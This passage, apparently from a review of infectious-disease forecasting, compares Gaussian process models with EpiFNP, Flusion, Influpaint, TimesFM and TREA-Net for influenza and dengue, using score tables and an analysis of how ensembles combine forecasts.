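| Delta density (models weekly changes) | 0.94 | 4.02 | 0.13 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.25 | 7.12 | 0.085 |
| GP | 1.45 | 2.27 | 0.28 |
| SARIMA | 2.12 | 3.81 | 0.34 |
| Recurrent neural network | 2.12 | 8.95 | 0.22 |

EpiFNP beat the GP on every measure. Its log score means that it typically gave the observed outcome about four times as much probability as the GP did. Among the ten models, the GP came fifth by RMSE, second by log score and sixth by calibration. The GP beat SARIMA on every measure at two, three and four weeks ahead, although SARIMA produced only point forecasts in this study and took its uncertainty from an ensemble of fits.

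The GP's good log score and poor calibration suggest that its intervals were too wide. If its errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1.45, intervals 2.4 times too wide would give a log score of about 2.3 and a calibration score of 0.25, close to the figures in the table. A log score suffers most when a forecast gives the actual outcome almost no probability, which rarely happens with wide intervals. The delta density model probably made such forecasts in some weeks, because its log score was 4.0, while well-calibrated normal forecasts with the same RMSE would score about 1.4.

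In another test, each model predicted one week ahead and then used its own predictions as data for the next week. The GP's RMSE at four weeks hardly changed, at 1.38, but its log score worsened from 2.27 to 5.51. EpiFNP's log score worsened only from 0.89 to 1.14. A forecaster who builds long forecasts from short ones can therefore make a GP's uncertainty estimates worse without noticing, because its point forecasts hardly change.

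COVID-19, whose symptoms resemble those of influenza, caused an unprecedented third peak in the 2019/20 season. The GP had the best log score of the baselines that season, but like most of them it missed the third peak. EpiFNP followed the peak more closely. This is the study's clearest evidence that a plain GP can perform worse than a more flexible related model in an unusual season, though the developers of EpiFNP ran both models.

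### Flusion and the value of extra surveillance data

The field has changed considerably since these studies. FluSight teams forecast influenza-like illness until 2019/20 and have forecast hospital admissions since 2021/22 (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*). When the 2023/24 season began, the record of hospital admissions contained only one typical influenza season.

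Ray and colleagues' model, Flusion, came first that season. Its main part uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. To make up for the short record, the team also trained the trees on data from two older surveillance systems: hospital admission rates from selected facilities, and an estimate of the share of doctor visits due to influenza. The trees predict the change from the latest value, separately for each quantile of the forecast. Flusion then averages their quantiles with those from a second version of the trees and from an autoregression.

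Flusion's relative weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better, was 0.61, compared with 0.73 for FluSight's ensemble and 0.91 for a baseline that continues the recent trend. Its 95% intervals contained 96.7% of outcomes. The forecasts used the data available at the time, and Flusion still ranked first when the evaluation excluded dates and places with large later revisions. But in northern states with two peaks, both Flusion and FluSight's ensemble often predicted a continued decline after the first peak.

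After the season, the team tested the parts separately. Every model in the table except the single-location model was trained on data from all locations together.

| Model | Training data | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and autoregression | Three systems for the trees | 0.618 | 95.8% |
| Trees | Three systems | 0.625 | 94.7% |
| Trees, one place at a time | Three systems | 0.780 | 89.1% |
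| Autoregression | Hospital admissions only | 0.815 | 91.7% |
| Trees | Hospital admissions only | 0.857 | 83.8% |

When trained only on hospital admissions, the linear autoregression forecast better than the far more flexible trees. The trees outperformed it when they were trained on data from three surveillance systems, because they then had more seasons to learn from. A comparison between Flusion and a GP would therefore have to train the GP on the same three systems, or it would mostly measure the value of the additional data.

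The autoregression also meets the definition of a GP, because its errors are normal and so, for any fixed coefficients, its values in different weeks are jointly normal. Forecasters don't call it one because they choose its coefficients rather than a kernel. Alone, it would have placed third among the teams' models. It predicted the fourth root of admission rates from the previous eight weeks, with an adjustment for Christmas, but didn't use values from earlier seasons as predictors. This result shows that a jointly normal model can compete with the leading influenza models a few weeks ahead, but not whether a seasonal kernel would do better or worse.

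### Influpaint and forecasts with several possible outcomes

*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (Lessler, 2026) describes Influpaint, which treats an influenza season as an image with weeks on one axis, places on the other and brightness showing incidence. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic images in small steps. To forecast, the model fills in the missing part of the current season's image to match the part already observed. The best version was trained on 30% real seasons and 70% simulated ones.

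When an epidemic could peak either early or late, a single GP tends to forecast a flat curve that averages the two possibilities. In principle, a diffusion model avoids this because it can generate some seasons with an early peak, others with a late one, and few in between.

In the preprint's retrospective test on the 2023–24 and 2024–25 seasons, Influpaint was competitive with FluSight's ensemble. The field had 32 FluSight models in the first season and 42 in the second. However, the test used revised data that the other teams had not had. Influpaint also took part in FluSight in real time from 2022 to 2025 and improved substantially over the three seasons. In 2024–25, its forecasts were highly accurate but somewhat overconfident. Lessler acknowledges that it did not outperform many existing approaches and adds that no single method is consistently best across seasons and targets.

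The gaps between the leading models can be small. Delphi's *season summary 2025*, from a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a mean weighted interval score (WIS) of 128.6 for the best influenza model and 140.8 for the ensemble, a difference of 9%. A different model had the lowest absolute error. Most of the models' 95% intervals contained fewer than 95% of outcomes, so a GP with well-calibrated intervals would address a common weakness even if its median forecasts were only average.

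### Pretrained models for dengue in Mexico

A pretrained time-series model is a neural network trained on a large collection of series from many fields. It can forecast a series that was not in its training data, often without further training, which makes it a direct alternative to GPs for diseases with short records. To make up for the short record, a GP uses knowledge that the analyst builds into the kernel, whereas a pretrained model uses patterns learned from other series.

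Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, used Google's forecasting model TimesFM to predict monthly dengue cases in about 2,450 Mexican municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025. They compared these forecasts with a version corrected using data that summarise each place's web searches, movement, weather and other conditions. The comparison did not include a Gaussian process model.

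The place data lowered the mean WIS by 0.0051 (95% confidence interval 0.0027 to 0.0081) one month ahead, but made no significant difference at three or six months. Even at one month, forecasts improved in only 47.6% of municipalities, and the mean fell because large gains in some places outweighed many small losses elsewhere.

Muslim and colleagues also grouped the results by how many cases later occurred. The place data made three-month forecasts worse for months with no cases and better for months with medium or high counts. Raising every forecast could produce the same pattern, as explained earlier for peak weeks. The one-month result is more convincing because scores improved in every group, including months without cases.

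The data on each place came from October 2023, so forecasts for earlier months used information that was not yet available. The team repeated the analysis with data from October 2025 and found nearly the same gain, which suggests that the data describe lasting features of each place. But the 2025 data come from after the entire test period, so this check cannot rule out that future information improved the forecasts.

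### Transferring a correction between countries

TREA-Net, which Shukla, Panja and colleagues (2026), in *TREA-Net*, developed for new surveillance systems, combines a neural or pretrained forecast with a mechanistic one. The mechanistic forecast comes from a version of the SIR model that includes rainfall and temperature. A small neural network learns from long dengue records in Colombia and Nicaragua how to correct the first forecast when it differs from the second. In a new country, the corrected forecast is

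$$\hat y=\hat y_B+\gamma\,g\,\Delta+\beta$$

Here ŷ<sub>B</sub> is the original forecast, Δ is the proposed correction and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that correction to apply. The new country's data determine only γ and β. For example, if the original forecast is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δ = −0.2, *g* = 0.5, γ = 1.2 and β = 0.01, the corrected forecast is 0.29.

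The team tested forecasts up to eight weeks ahead in Malaysia and Mexico, where the models could use only 78 or 104 weeks of local data. The table gives the mean absolute error in weekly cases. TiRex is another pretrained model, and N-HiTS is a neural network the team trained on the local data.

| Model | Malaysia, 78 weeks | Malaysia, 104 weeks | Mexico, 78 weeks | Mexico, 104 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
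| ARIMA | 75.7 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 96.7 |
| Mechanistic model alone | 1,334.9 | 557.2 | 72.0 | 66.7 |
| N-HiTS | 28.4 | 29.0 | 68.7 | 61.0 |
| TiRex | 23.8 | 26.6 | 54.9 | 60.1 |
| TiRex with TREA-Net | 22.6 | 25.5 | 52.4 | 51.2 |

TiRex was not trained on dengue data from either country, yet it beat every uncorrected model that was. TREA-Net reduced TiRex's error by 7% on average. Although the mechanistic model was useless by itself in Malaysia, removing it as an input raised the error at 104 weeks by 7.5% there and by 11.5% in Mexico.

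The comparison did not include a GP, although analysts often recommend one for data like its 78-week record. It also had no baseline that carries the latest count forward, so the table does not show how difficult the task was. The large errors of ARIMA, a parametric model, do not indicate how large a GP's errors would be, because a GP could use a fixed yearly period and share information between states.

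### What a GP could add to an ensemble

A model can improve an ensemble without being the best model in it, as long as its errors differ from those of the others. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of their average's error is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{4}$$

Suppose the best available model has an error standard deviation of 1 and a GP has one of 1.2.

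| Correlation of the errors | Standard deviation of the average's error |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 |

The plain average of the two forecasts is more accurate than the better model alone whenever the correlation between their errors is below 0.65. With the best possible weights, including the GP improves accuracy at any correlation below 0.83, the ratio of the two error standard deviations.

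Forecasts of the same epidemic often have highly correlated errors because the models all miss the same unexpected change in cases. This may be why adding the autoregression to Flusion's trees lowered the relative WIS only from 0.625 to 0.618. A GP that uses the same recent counts might add just as little, but one that matches whole seasons, as in the 2015 dengue competition, is more likely to make different errors.

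The way an ensemble combines forecasts also affects the result. Suppose one model predicts 40 cases and a GP predicts 80, each with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging their quantiles gives a forecast of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, even though both models gave 60 almost no probability. Averaging their probabilities gives a forecast with peaks near 40 and 80 and a standard deviation of 21. FluSight produced both kinds of ensemble in 2023/24. They performed very similarly overall, but Ray and colleagues found that averaging probabilities gave slightly better calibration.

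CDC's official ensemble is the median of the individual models' forecasts, so if a GP were the only one of 30 models to predict a late peak, it would barely change the ensemble. Health officials would see the GP's prediction only if they also looked at the individual forecasts.

### Defeats and missing tests

The two influenza studies in which GPs performed worse than other models tested particular GP designs. Saad and Mansinghka's periodic GPs used only the date as an input, and their third GP had no seasonal kernel. EpiFNP may have outperformed the GP it was compared with because of learned features, noise that changes during the season, or better tuning. A GP can also use learned features and changing noise, so the result is stronger evidence against that particular GP than against GPs in general.

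FluSight's results do not show how GPs rank against other models, because Ray and colleagues gave the other teams' models anonymous labels and CDC's evaluations do not give a rank for GPs. The German evaluation of 2024/25 and the New Zealand evaluation do not give one either, for the reasons given earlier. The lack of a published rank is not evidence that GPs forecast badly.

To run the missing test, a team could build on Flusion's experiments by training a GP on the same three surveillance systems, with a kernel that links places and systems as well as weeks, and submitting its forecasts in real time for several seasons. The autoregression, which had a relative WIS of 0.815 using hospital admissions alone, would be a suitable minimum standard. If the GP did no better, its kernel would add computing time without improving accuracy.
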